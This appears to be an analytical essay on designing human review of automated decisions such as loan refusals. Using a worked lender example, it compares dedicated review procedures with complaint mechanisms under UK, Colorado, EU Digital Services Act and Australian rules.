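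Fees discourage people with small claims most, since few people would pay £30 to dispute a £20 charge. Requests under the GDPR are normally free. Indirect costs can have the same effect. The Colorado draft would forbid operators to require a notarised statement of identity unless they pay for the notary. Operators should state that a review is free even where the law already requires it to be, because people who have dealt with lawyers may assume otherwise.

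People also need to know whether a decision takes effect while it is under review. The August draft would put an adverse outcome on hold during a review "where possible", but a tenant who doesn't know this may move out anyway. A borrower who wrongly assumes that a hold applies may stop paying and default. A refused application leaves little to suspend, although the lender could keep its quoted interest rate open.

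Finally, the operator should state whether a reviewer can make the result worse. Someone who asked for £10,000 and was offered £4,000 may not dare to request a review if it could lead to no loan at all. More people with good cases will come forward if the result cannot get worse.

### A specific notice and a vague one

A lender that followed this advice might write to our applicant as follows:

> We refused your application for a £5,000 loan on 3 March. Software made the decision, and no employee looked at your application. The main reason was a £340 debt to a phone company, which your credit reference agency, Northfile, lists as unpaid. You scored 560, and we lend to people who score 600 or more. Without this debt, you would have scored 615. You can ask for a person to review this refusal for any reason, free of charge, until 3 September. You can ask through the link below, by phone or in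 writing, and someone else can ask for you with your permission. You can also send anything that might help, such as a bank statement showing that you paid the debt. If you have no documents, you can tell us what happened. The reviewer can approve the loan, offer a different amount or confirm the refusal. We will reply within one month and keep your quoted interest rate open until then. You can also ask Northfile to correct its record.

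Many people receive something closer to this:

> After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a loan at this time. We based our decision on our lending criteria and on information from a range of sources, including credit reference agencies. If you are unhappy with our service, please visit our help pages.

The vague letter doesn't mention a debt, so the applicant can't know to send proof that the debt is gone. The applicant also can't ask the right agency to correct its record, so the next lender may refuse for the same reason. The phrase "careful consideration" suggests that a person made the decision, so someone who knows about the right to human intervention could assume that it doesn't apply. The applicant has no reason to think that a review exists. The help pages are for people who are unhappy with the service, and this applicant's problem is the refusal.

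The specific letter has some drawbacks. The lender needs software that can calculate the score without the debt, and the letter reveals the lender's threshold, which a few applicants might exploit. If that worries the lender, it can leave out all three scores. The applicant can manage without them, but still needs to be told about the debt, the agency's name and how to request a review.

### Do the notices appear, and do people understand them?

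The best evidence on whether operators send notices comes from hiring in New York City. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that requires employers that use certain automated tools to notify candidates at least ten business days beforehand and to publish the results of a bias audit. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

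This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Many may not use such tools, and the law gives employers considerable discretion over whether theirs are covered. But neither the investigators nor a job candidate could tell an employer with no duty from one that ignored its duty.

A later audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), suggests that the problem persisted. In it, the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's consumer protection agency had enforced the law. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. This is weak evidence that candidates were satisfied, because about three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline didn't reach the right place.

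European platforms produce enormous numbers of statements of reasons, and the larger ones must also send them to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days in late 2023 and early 2024. A considerable share of the records contained inconsistencies, and X's were the worst. The platforms may have improved since then. The database also can't show whether users understood the statements they received.

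The evidence on understanding is older and comes mostly from social media. In *Censored, suspended, shadowbanned* (2018), Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 people whose posts or accounts had been restricted by platforms. Many didn't know what they had done wrong and came up with their own explanations, such as political bias or reports from hostile users. Those who had appealed often found the process opaque. The respondents had come to a website that collected reports of takedowns, so they were probably more aggrieved than the average user. The survey also predates the Digital Services Act.

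In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. About 37% didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, though this may be partly because moderators explained the clearer cases more often. A refused loan matters more than a deleted post, so a borrower might read a refusal letter more carefully. Colorado and California will be better places to test the effect of explanations once their notices start in January 2027.

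## How a dedicated review procedure works

Suppose our loan applicant receives the specific refusal letter, which mentions the £340 phone debt, and on 10 March asks the lender for a review. If the lender has a dedicated procedure, the request goes through nine steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and identity check | The person's message, in any form | An open case and an acknowledgement |
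| Sorting by urgency | The case and the likely harm | A priority and a due date |
| Suspension | The decision's effects and start date | A hold, or a reason for refusing one |
| Collecting the file | The system's data and the person's evidence | One file that contains both |
| Assignment | The file and a list of free reviewers | A named reviewer who had no part in the decision |
| Decision | The complete file | A confirmed, changed or new decision |
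| Reasons | The reviewer's findings | A written reply |
| Remedy | The reviewer's decision | A loan, a payment or a working account |
| Escalation | A reply that the person still disputes | A second review or a route outside the operator |

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a UK operator must act on a request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the same person has made several, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reason for it within the first month. The lender therefore has until 10 April to answer our applicant. An extension would move the deadline to 10 June, but the lender could hardly justify one for a dispute over a single debt. Some details may change because the ICO has to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected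 later in the year.

If a lender has four weeks to complete a review and spends three of them finding the file, its reviewer has one week left. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules (2026) would require an operator to acknowledge a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. The acknowledgement would also have to explain how the operator will process the request.

### Recognising a request

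UK law gives people separate rights to make representations about a solely automated decision, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. The ICO expects that people may exercise all three at once. If our applicant writes, "I paid this debt two years ago, so please get someone to look at my application again," the applicant is giving a view, asking for a person and disputing the refusal in one message. The lender should open a single case. If it had a separate form for each right, it might file the message as a comment that nobody needed to answer.

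Many people will ask for a review without using that word. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, considers a resident who tells the council that an automated output is wrong. The council has to work out whether this is a request for review or an objection, since either would create legal duties. Staff who answer the phone therefore need to recognise a request, or the one-month deadline may pass before it reaches the right team.

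In an older blog post, the ICO suggested that a web page announcing an automated decision should show people how to contact a member of staff who can intervene. The Colorado draft would require at least two ways to submit a request, each regularly monitored by someone able to process requests. This monitoring should prevent the worst failure at this step, which is that nobody reads the form.

The identity check protects the applicant, because the reply will contain financial details. The Colorado draft would have operators match the check to the sensitivity of the data and the harm an impostor could do. They should use information they already hold where possible, and delete anything extra they collect as soon as practical. An operator that can't confirm someone's identity must say so and explain how to fix the problem.

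A common mistake in identity checks is to ask for too much evidence. Our applicant proved their identity to the lender a week earlier, so demanding a certified passport copy would be pointless. The lender could also begin the review during the check, as long as it sends nothing out until the check is complete.

### Review everything, or filter first?

An operator that receives many requests may want to screen out weak ones before they reach a reviewer. Public bodies have long experience of this. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws lessons on challenging algorithms from Australian administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions about people. People there generally need "standing" to challenge a decision, for example because it affected them, and a tribunal can review a decision only if legislation gives it that power.

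Those filters depend on who is asking for a review and what kind of decision they dispute. An operator can apply similar tests in a minute or two. A filter for weak cases is much harder to justify, because someone has to read the file to know whether a case is weak.

Suppose a lender receives 200 requests a year and a full review takes half an hour. A filter that takes ten minutes per request and rejects 40% of them would use about 33 hours and save 40 hours of review. The lender would gain less than seven hours and would turn away some people with good cases. If each review took three hours, the same filter would save 240 hours of review, so filtering makes more sense for complicated decisions. Using software as the filter would take even less staff time, but anyone it rejected would have asked for a person and received a second automated decision.

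### Urgency and suspension

The sorting step should identify people who will suffer harm before the normal deadline. The ICO tells operators to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate a decision's effects within a certain time. If an operator takes cases in order of arrival, a tenant who must leave on Friday may wait behind forty customers disputing their credit limits. The operator can't always tell from its records who is at risk of this, so the request form could ask whether the person expects any harm before the reply is due, and on what date.

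Urgent cases usually also raise the question of whether to suspend the decision during review. The Colorado draft would require a hold where possible, and Contestability's summary of Thornhill's comment on the rules describes a broader aim of protecting against avoidable harm while review is pending. For example, a landlord might keep a flat off the market for a week, or a lender might delay reporting a disputed default to a credit agency.

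An operator can also suspend part of a decision. A bank that has frozen an account over suspected fraud may have good reason to block transfers to new recipients, but it could still let the customer's usual rent payment through. This protects the customer from eviction and would be of little use to a fraudster.

A hold can fail because the review team that grants it doesn't control everyone who acts on the decision. The team may suspend a debt decision on Monday, but an outside collection firm may still phone the customer on Tuesday because nobody told it about the hold. Holds also give people a reason to request review just to gain time. Quick reviews are the best protection against this, since someone with no case gains little from a six-day hold.

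### Collecting the file

The reviewer needs the information the system used and any relevant information it lacked. The ICO says operators should give reviewers access to all the relevant data and original facts behind the decision, and require them to consider any new evidence from the affected person.

The operator should save the data the system used at the time of the decision, because records change. If the lender orders a new credit report on 20 March and the agency has already removed the debt, the reviewer will see a clean record and no reason for the refusal. The reviewer might approve the loan, which would help the applicant, but would not discover that the agency's records had been wrong, so the lender would have no reason to check its other refusals.

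Operators that buy their systems depend on the supplier for part of the review file. Under the Colorado draft, developers should, where appropriate, include instructions for identifying the main factors behind an output that influenced a particular decision. Without these instructions, a lender may have only a score, such as 560, to give its reviewer.

Third parties may hold other data. Under Colorado's October draft, if an operator doesn't possess or control the relevant personal data, it has 15 days to give the person a list of every third party that does. Crenshaw considers 15 days too short and asks for 45, but that would be too slow for anyone who needs the list to prepare a review. If the review also takes up to 45 days, the person might receive the list only on the day the operator confirms its decision.

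Under the August draft, when a decision goes against someone because information was missing, the operator needn't accept that information until the person requests human review. A job candidate who left two dates off an employment history would therefore have to start a formal review to supply them. The employer would save time by accepting the dates and processing the application again, and the candidate could still request a review if refused.

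Once the file is complete, the operator assigns a reviewer. Under the draft, the reviewer should, "whenever feasible", be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Assignment often fails in small organisations because the manager who chose the system's threshold may be the only person who understands it.

### A new decision, or a check for error?

The operator has to decide whether the reviewer will check for error or make a full new decision. A reviewer checking for error determines whether the system worked as intended, while one making a new decision considers the facts and decides what the result should be.

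Australian law offers both merits review and judicial review. Lyons and colleagues explain that in a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, the law and the policy to find the right decision, and can replace the old one. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful. If it finds a fault, it can't make the new decision itself, but it can order the original decision-maker to decide again.

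A check for error is quick, and two reviewers will usually reach the same result, but it would miss the wrong debt record in our applicant's file. A new decision could correct this, but it would take longer and introduce some inconsistency. The Australian approach suggests that reviewers can limit that inconsistency by establishing the facts afresh but following the same policy as everyone else. The lender's reviewer would then keep the threshold of 600, disregard the debt, and find that the applicant scores 615.

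The Colorado draft has the reviewer either examine the system or consider the person's evidence, depending on which could change the outcome. This avoids unnecessary work, but the reviewer must diagnose the problem before knowing how closely to read the file. Reading a bank statement takes two minutes, so it seems safer to read the person's evidence in every case.

UK law is less clear on whether a person has to make the new decision. Shoosmiths asks whether it would be enough to rerun the automated process with inputs that a person has checked, and says that guidance and case law are needed. The ICO's draft, published two months later, partly answers this by saying that reviewers should assess any reconsideration before the operator applies it. The lender could therefore rerun its model, but a person would have to examine the new result.

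Shoosmiths similarly explains that a decision remains automated even if a human determines the input data. If so, just rerunning the model would produce another solely automated decision, and the applicant could ask for a review of that one too.

The Colorado draft says automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in the human review, yet it lets a review include running the corrected system again. Perhaps the drafters meant to stop reviewers from using the software for advice while allowing them to repair it, but they should say so. Reviewers also need to know whether they may use software to summarise a 300-page file. A summary could save hours, but the reviewer would probably not notice if it left out a crucial page.

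### In writing or in person?

Most reviews can take place in writing, which leaves a record. Our applicant's case, for example, depends on one document. A conversation is better when the dispute concerns someone's conduct or when the person struggles to write. A courier accused of faking a delivery might explain a confusing set of location records in a ten-minute call, while doing so in writing could take several rounds of questions. An operator can make writing the default, offer a call to anyone who asks, and keep a note of what both sides say.

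A fair hearing doesn't have to involve a meeting. According to Lyons and colleagues, best practice in Australian government is to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and give them a chance to respond. Private operators could do the same during a review. Suppose the lender's reviewer accepts that the debt is gone but now thinks the applicant's income is too low. The reviewer should put this to the applicant before confirming the refusal, because the applicant has had no reason to send evidence about income and may have had a pay rise since applying. This might add a few days, which the lender should allow for within the month.

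### Reasons, remedies and a second level

In Australia, a person entitled to challenge a decision can request a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. The Colorado draft would require something similar after a review. The operator would have to state whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision, what type of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered and why they led to that result. The reasons would have to address the evidence provided and couldn't just repeat the system's general logic.

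A common failure is the standard reply, "We have reviewed your application and our decision was correct." The lender could instead write, "Your bank statement shows that you paid the £340 debt, so we ignored the debt." This reply is barely longer, and it shows the applicant that somebody read the statement.

A successful review has no effect until the operator carries out the new decision. A platform might restore a courier's account, only for the system to suspend it again the next day because the data that triggered the first suspension is still there. The reviewer's decision therefore needs to reach every system that uses the old one, and the operator should close the case only after someone has checked that the change worked. If the original remedy is no longer available, for instance because a flat has gone to another tenant, the reviewer should be able to offer something else.

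The Australian system has several levels of review for people who lose and want to go further. The agency usually reviews its own decision first, and an outside body may then review the merits. Courts can examine whether the process was lawful. Each level can correct mistakes made at the level below, but each also takes time, and some people with good cases will give up along the way.

A private operator gains less from a second internal review, especially if the second reviewer works alongside the first and reads the same file under the same rules. In most cases, one careful review followed by directions to a regulator, an ombudsman or a court would be better. A second review makes sense for decisions with very serious consequences, provided that the second reviewer is more senior or has different expertise. It should be optional, so that people can go to an outside body after the first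 review.

These lessons from administrative law are useful, but they don't show what will work for a lender or a landlord. Lyons and colleagues chose Australia partly because its system had developed over forty years. They compiled their list of features informally, drawing on the lead author's legal training and government experience, and didn't test any review procedure for algorithms. They also point out that an official can write a statement of reasons far more easily than an operator can explain an opaque model.

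### Correcting one case, or every case like it

Our applicant's review may reveal a fault that affected other people. But Lyons and colleagues warn that reviewing individual decisions may not expose problems built into an algorithm, such as discrimination. In Australian government, an ombudsman can investigate wider faults that no single case would show. For algorithms, Lyons and colleagues suggest third-party audits.

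When a review identifies a fault, the operator can look for other affected cases without waiting for an audit. Suppose the lender searches its records and finds 300 refusals that relied on old debts from the same phone company, and 90 of those applicants, including ours, would have passed without the debt. Correcting only our applicant's case would cost the lender least, but it would leave 89 people with refusals that the lender has good reason to think are wrong. Most of them will never request a review, perhaps because they assumed the lender was right.

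The lender should check whether those debts were paid and, where they were, offer to reconsider the refusals without waiting for applicants to ask. It shouldn't issue the loans automatically, because some people will have borrowed elsewhere or no longer want the money. The other 210 would have been refused anyway, so the lender need only tell them about the doubtful record and which agency holds it. This takes work and may invite complaints, but the lender will gain some customers it should have accepted originally.

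The argument for reopening old cases is weaker when the reviewer merely exercised judgment. If a reviewer approves one applicant because of an unusual illness, the lender can't search its database for everyone in similar circumstances, but it can consider whether its application form should ask about them.

### Records and repairs

The Colorado draft lists what an operator must record about each review:

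- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the person sent;
- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output;
- a written justification.

The list omits the system's version, although the draft elsewhere requires operators to disclose the version number where there is one. Operators should record the version for every decision, along with any thresholds in force that day. If the lender updated its model on 5 March, a reviewer who tests the 3 March refusal on the current version may get a different score and misunderstand the original decision.

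The list also refers to the evidence "available" to the reviewer, but a reviewer could have forty pages available and open none of them. In the comment, Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. A short note on each important document would be enough. Recording the time spent also helps, because fifty seconds is too short to read forty pages.

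These records matter most when the reviewer confirms the decision. The draft treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but when a reviewer properly confirms a refusal, the file is the only evidence of a meaningful review. Shoosmiths argues that operators have a duty to check the quality of their reviewers' work. A second person could re-examine a sample of confirmed refusals each month, because counting reversals will not reveal mistakes in them.

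The ICO advises operators to monitor the results of reviews, since regular reversals may indicate a problem with the system. But the reversal rate alone is hard to interpret. If a lender reverses 30 of 40 reviewed refusals, its model may be poor, or perhaps only people with excellent evidence asked for a review. If it reverses none, the model may be excellent, or the reviewers may be deferring to it.

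The causes of reversals are more informative than the reversal rate. Reviewers can record whether each reversal came from wrong data, missing data, a malfunction, an unsuitable rule or unusual personal circumstances. If one credit agency's records cause six reversals in a month, they deserve attention even if the lender refused 3,000 people. The operator should decide in advance how many reversals with the same cause will trigger an investigation, because each case is easy to explain away as it arrives.

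Someone responsible for the system then has to repair it or explain in writing why no repair is needed. Otherwise reviewers may correct the same mistake for years, while everyone who doesn't ask for a review continues to suffer from it. Before putting a repaired version into use, the operator can test it on the cases that reviewers reversed, and should also test it on a sample of those they confirmed, since fixing one error can easily introduce another.

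## Handling review through a complaint mechanism, and choosing between the two

Many operators have no procedure for reviewing decisions, but nearly all of them have a way to take complaints. If our loan applicant's lender has only a complaints process, the message of 10 March about the £340 debt goes to the complaints team, along with messages about rude staff and a broken app.

A complaints team usually acknowledges the complaint, investigates, decides whether to uphold it, offers a remedy and explains where the person can go next. A human review can happen inside this process, but a complaint handler mostly asks whether the organisation did something wrong, whereas a reviewer asks what the decision should be. In our applicant's case the answers differ. The lender used a recognised credit agency, applied its normal threshold and sent a clear letter. A handler could fairly conclude that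 the lender did nothing wrong and reject the complaint, leaving the applicant with no loan even though they would have passed without the debt.

### What a complaints team has to add

The team first has to notice that a complaint disputes a decision. Someone might write, "I spent forty minutes on hold, and then you turned me down over a bill I've paid." A handler who files this under waiting times will apologise for the wait and leave the refusal unreviewed. The ICO's *What do we do when we receive a complaint?* (2026) suggests asking what outcome the person wants, such as a changed decision, an apology or a new process. Every complaint form should ask this, because people can answer it without knowing data protection law. A person who assumes the refusal is final may ask only for an apology, so the handler should also check whether the lender has recently made a decision about them.

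The case then has to reach someone who can change the decision. Complaint handlers can often refund a charge, but few can approve a loan. If the handler asks an underwriter whether the refusal followed the lender's policy, the underwriter will say yes without reconsidering the application. The handler should instead send the underwriter the bank statement and ask for a new decision.

Even strict complaint rules can leave this out. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British lenders. Its *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require them to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially, and to consider what redress is appropriate. Its *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require them to let customers complain free of charge. But a lender may close a complaint by offering redress without accepting that the complaint is right. That might be a good answer to a complaint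 about a late statement, but it also means the lender could send our applicant £75 for the inconvenience and still refuse the £5,000 loan they wanted.

### Three British deadlines for one message

In the UK, the same message can start three different clocks.

| How the lender treats the message | What the lender must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection complaint | Acknowledge it within 30 days, then give an outcome without undue delay | 9 April for the acknowledgement |
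| Request for human intervention | Act on it within one month, unless an extension applies | 10 April |
| Financial complaint | Send a final response, or explain the delay, within eight weeks | 5 May |

The duty to handle data protection complaints is the newest of the three. Since 19 June 2026, every organisation that handles personal data has had to give people a clear way to complain, to investigate complaints appropriately and to tell people the outcome, as the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026) explains. The ICO's research found that many businesses were unprepared. Among those that had heard of the Data (Use and Access) Act, more than two in three didn't know whether the change applied to them or wrongly thought it didn't.

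A data protection complaint and a request for human intervention are easy to confuse. The ICO's *Preparing to receive complaints* says that, under the act, a person can complain if they consider that an organisation has infringed data protection law in connection with their personal data. Someone who asks for human intervention doesn't need to allege an infringement. Our applicant might believe that the lender broke the law by using inaccurate data, or might just want a person to look at the application. The government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists the two duties as separate changes, and a lender that merges them can easily miss a deadline. If it logs our applicant's message only as a data protection complaint, it could acknowledge the message on 9 April and believe that it is on time, even though the whole review is due the next day.

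Under the ICO's *How do we prepare to handle data protection complaints?*, operators may adapt an existing complaints process instead of building a separate one. They must accept a complaint however it arrives and whichever employee receives it, so they can't insist on a particular form. For example, a tenant could complain to the landlord's employee who comes to fix the boiler.

When a complaint covers several issues, the ICO requires the organisation to answer the data protection part first if it can. The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* take a similar approach to complaints about payment services, which firms must normally answer within 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. If only part of a complaint concerns payment services, the firm must answer that part within these limits and may choose to answer the rest by then too.

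A complaints team could answer everything by the earliest deadline or split the case. Answering everything together is simpler and works for most short complaints. Splitting the case is better when one part needs a long investigation, such as an alleged leak of the applicant's file. The team also has to check which deadline is earliest, because it isn't always the one for review. For example, a bank that blocks a payment may have to answer a complaint about it within about three weeks, but have a month to respond to a request for human intervention.

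Some organisations told the ICO that they would struggle to log mixed complaints because their systems allow only one reference number per case. The ICO replied that systems vary too much for it to give detailed guidance. If a case can have only one number and one due date, a review may end up with the complaint's deadline of 5 May.

### Eight weeks, then the ombudsman

The main strength of the British system for financial complaints is that customers can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service once the firm has sent its final response, or eight weeks have passed without one. The service is free for consumers, and the ombudsman's final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

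The wait before that is the main weakness. In MoneySavingExpert's *Justice delayed* (2019), the site's founder, Martin Lewis, called the eight-week rule outdated at a time of near-instant lending decisions. The limit still applies, and the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Complaint number 202500432* (2026) confirmed that the FCA has no discretion to shorten it for one urgent complaint. A lender is free to reply in three days, but our applicant can't make it do so.

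Taking a complaint to the ombudsman adds further time. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) reports that the service resolved more than 225,000 cases in 2024/25, and that people withdrew or abandoned over 10% of them before receiving a first assessment. Some may have settled with the firm, but others probably gave up. Cases took over three weeks longer on average to reach a first assessment when key information arrived late or staff had to chase it. The service therefore plans to collect information earlier, although about a quarter of people surveyed said this could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. A lender that has already reviewed the decision properly can help by sending the ombudsman the credit report, the bank statement and the reviewer's notes at the start.

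An ombudsman is also better placed to judge how the lender behaved than to decide whether it should lend. Ombudsmen assess what is fair and reasonable by the standards that applied at the time, and they generally don't overrule a firm's commercial judgement. Our applicant might therefore win compensation, and perhaps a fresh decision, because the lender ignored proof of payment, but shouldn't expect an order to grant the loan.

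The outside route is weaker for complaints that concern only data protection, because the ICO will usually ask people to complain to the organisation first and can't award compensation (ICO, 2026).

### Platform complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to providing human review through a complaint mechanism. Article 20 of the final text from the Council of the European Union requires online platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. It must also give a reasoned reply.

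A photographer whose account a filter has suspended can therefore win by showing that the pictures broke no law or rule, or that the photographer's conduct didn't justify the suspension, without having to show that the platform behaved badly. The legal scholar Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, infers from the duty to reverse decisions that platforms may only disable disputed content at first, and may not delete it until the time for complaints has run out. Otherwise the photographer could win the complaint and get the account back without the pictures.

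Article 20's requirement for human involvement is less demanding. Platforms must take these decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. One employee could arguably supervise software that drafts thousands of replies a day. As in Article 22 of the GDPR, the word "solely" leaves room to argue about how little the person may do. Husovec considers a proper response to the user's objections the minimum, and a standard reply would not provide one.

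Article 20 doesn't apply to small platforms, and Husovec points out that users can't use it to contest a warning label on a post. It requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no fixed deadline. If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, the act requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing that person's complaints for a reasonable period.

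Article 21 adds outside dispute bodies, which national regulators certify for their independence and expertise. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* notes that users don't have to complain to the platform first, although Husovec expects most to start there because it is free. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes these bodies as faster and more cost-effective than going to court, but 90 days can still be too slow for a seller whose income depends on an account.

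If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing, unless they manifestly acted in bad faith. Husovec argues that these small costs will add up and push platforms to make fewer mistakes in their own reviews. He isn't a neutral judge of the idea, because he and Lenka Fiala proposed and tested it before it became part of the act. But the reasoning is sound as long as losing costs the platform more than winning. If a body charged the user €20 and the platform €200 whatever the result, as in one of Husovec's examples, the platform wouldn't save any money by deciding correctly.

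The platform can still refuse to follow the body's decision. Husovec calls these decisions "systemically but not individually binding", because a platform that routinely ignored them without good reason would breach its duty to engage in good faith. Other commentators think good faith only requires the platform to take part. On that reading, a platform could lose every case and pay the fees without restoring any accounts. The body also has to apply the platform's rules, which the platform can change.

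### A yardstick from the United Nations

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) are not binding and don't mention automated decisions, but Principle 31 sets out what makes a grievance process outside the courts effective. The process should be:

- legitimate, so that the people it is meant for trust it;
- accessible, with help for those who face barriers;
- predictable, with a known procedure, time frame and range of outcomes;
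- equitable, so that people have the information and advice they need to take part on fair terms;
- transparent about the progress of each case and about how well the process works;
- compatible with human rights in its outcomes;
- a source of continuous learning.

A process that a company runs itself should also be based on dialogue with the people who use it. According to the official commentary, a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. The company should seek a solution that both sides accept, and an independent third party should decide if they can't agree.

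This criticism applies whether a complaint handler or a specialist does the review. Dialogue can sometimes help. The lender and our applicant might agree on £4,000 over a longer term, for example. But if the lender won't change its decision, the applicant needs someone outside the firm to review it. The British financial complaints system meets this need best because the ombudsman can bind the firm. The Digital Services Act partly meets it, and a dedicated procedure with no outside route does not, however expert its reviewers are.

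A complaint mechanism can be accessible but unpredictable. People know how to complain, but our applicant couldn't tell from a page headed "Complaints" that a person might reconsider the loan decision.

### Why most Australian respondents wanted existing processes

Responses to a 2019 Australian consultation bear on whether operators need to build a new review procedure. The consultation covered a proposed AI ethics framework, which included a draft principle that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reviewed the 116 public responses and analysed the 65 that mentioned appeals, redress or similar terms. Most of these treated challenges to algorithmic decisions as similar to challenges to human ones, and as needing the same processes, with an emphasis on human review.

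National Australia Bank, for instance, wanted the same accountability for both kinds of decision. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists wanted patients to keep using the regulators and health ombudsmen that already deal with complaints about care. Only a few respondents considered whether these processes would suit algorithms. One of them, Deakin University, suggested that people might need new institutions to challenge an algorithm's design.

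This is much stronger evidence of what organisations were willing to support than of what works. Most of the responses came from academics and the private sector, and the study doesn't report how large the majority was. Businesses also have a reason to prefer a process they have already paid for. Lyons and colleagues suggest that respondents may have liked existing processes out of familiarity or because they couldn't imagine others, but accept that the existing processes may be the best ones.

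They give Australia's "robodebt" scheme as a warning. Over four years, the government used an automated system that compared welfare payments with tax returns and raised debts against people, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. People could appeal to an existing tribunal, and it overturned some debts because of faults in the system itself. But the government kept using the system, and conceded only after a class action that it was unlawful.

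The scheme shows a risk in both designs, because specialist reviewers would have had the same problem if nobody had to act on their findings.

### The lender case in both designs

If the lender has a dedicated review procedure, the applicant gets the loan before the end of March at the interest rate originally quoted, and the lender finds the other refusals based on similar debts.

Now suppose the lender has only an ordinary complaints team. A handler finds that the lender followed its policy, rejects the complaint on 28 April and suggests contacting the credit agency. The applicant can go to the ombudsman, but the quoted rate has expired. The lender records one complaint about "lending", not upheld, and doesn't look for others.

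The complaints team is the better choice if something else also went wrong. Suppose an employee left details of the refusal on a voicemail that the applicant shares with a flatmate. A reviewer would approve the loan and probably do nothing about the voicemail. A complaint handler could investigate it, apologise and pay compensation.

A complaint can also be better when a review reaches the wrong result. If the lender's reviewer wrongly confirms the refusal on 10 April, the applicant may have to make a formal complaint before going to the ombudsman. If the applicant complains that day, the lender could take until 5 June to reply, almost three months after the first message. If that first message had counted as a complaint, the applicant could have gone to the ombudsman after 5 May.

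| | Complaint mechanism | Dedicated procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Familiar and open to any grievance, but staff may overlook the disputed decision | Clear purpose, but people must know that it exists |
| Speed | Often slower, with up to eight weeks in British finance | Usually faster, with one month for qualifying British decisions |
| Expertise | Good at investigating conduct and service | Good at the decision and the system behind it |
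| Independence | Often a separate team, sometimes with an ombudsman afterwards | Often close to the department that made the decision |
| Cost | Little to set up, more for each disputed decision | More to set up, less for each review |
| Remedy | Apology or compensation, and a new decision only if someone has the authority | A new decision, but rarely compensation |
| Data produced | Patterns across the whole business | Causes of error in a particular system |

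Which design is cheaper depends on the number of requests. Suppose a dedicated procedure costs £30,000 a year to maintain, plus £20 per review, while a complaints team spends £80 on each disputed decision because it has to find the right underwriter and explain the case. At 200 requests a year, the complaints team costs £16,000 and the dedicated procedure £34,000. They cost the same at 500 requests. At 2,000, the complaints team costs £160,000 and the dedicated procedure £70,000.

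The data differ in kind as well as quantity. The FCA's *Treating complainants fairly* (2019) requires British financial firms to analyse the causes of complaints to find recurring problems. A small lender may receive too few complaints to show a pattern. The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* describes one firm that dealt with this by also studying ombudsman decisions. But complaint entries, such as "lending, upheld", are often too general to help the people who maintain a faulty model.

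### One way in, separate handling behind it

An operator can take review requests through its familiar complaints channel and still give them a proper review. Our applicant would use the same form, phone number or address as everyone else. The form would include the question "Do you want us to change a decision?" If the applicant answers yes, or if a handler sees from the message that the applicant is disputing a decision, the lender opens a review. If the message also mentions the voicemail, the lender opens a complaint as well.

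The two cases need linked reference numbers, such as 4471-R and 4471-C, and separate due dates. One employee should be responsible for keeping the applicant informed about both, because otherwise the reviewer and the complaints team may each assume that the other has replied. The review shouldn't wait for the voicemail investigation. If the reviewer approves the loan on 24 March, the applicant should hear that day.

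When a message is unclear, the lender should open a review. An unnecessary review wastes perhaps half an hour of the lender's time, but an applicant whose request for review is mistaken for a comment on the service may lose the loan.

Under the FCA's rules, a firm doesn't have to send a full final response once the customer has accepted its offer in writing, provided the offer explained how to take the complaint further. An applicant who accepts £75 for the voicemail shouldn't also give up the review of the loan, so the firm should state in the offer which complaint it settles.

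The lender should also treat the applicant's message as a financial complaint from the start if it qualifies. It often will, because the FCA's definition covers most expressions of dissatisfaction about a financial service that allege loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The reviewer's reply can then serve as the final response on the loan and include details of the ombudsman. If the reviewer confirms the refusal on 24 March, the applicant can go to the ombudsman the same week instead of starting another eight-week period.

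### Which design suits which operator?

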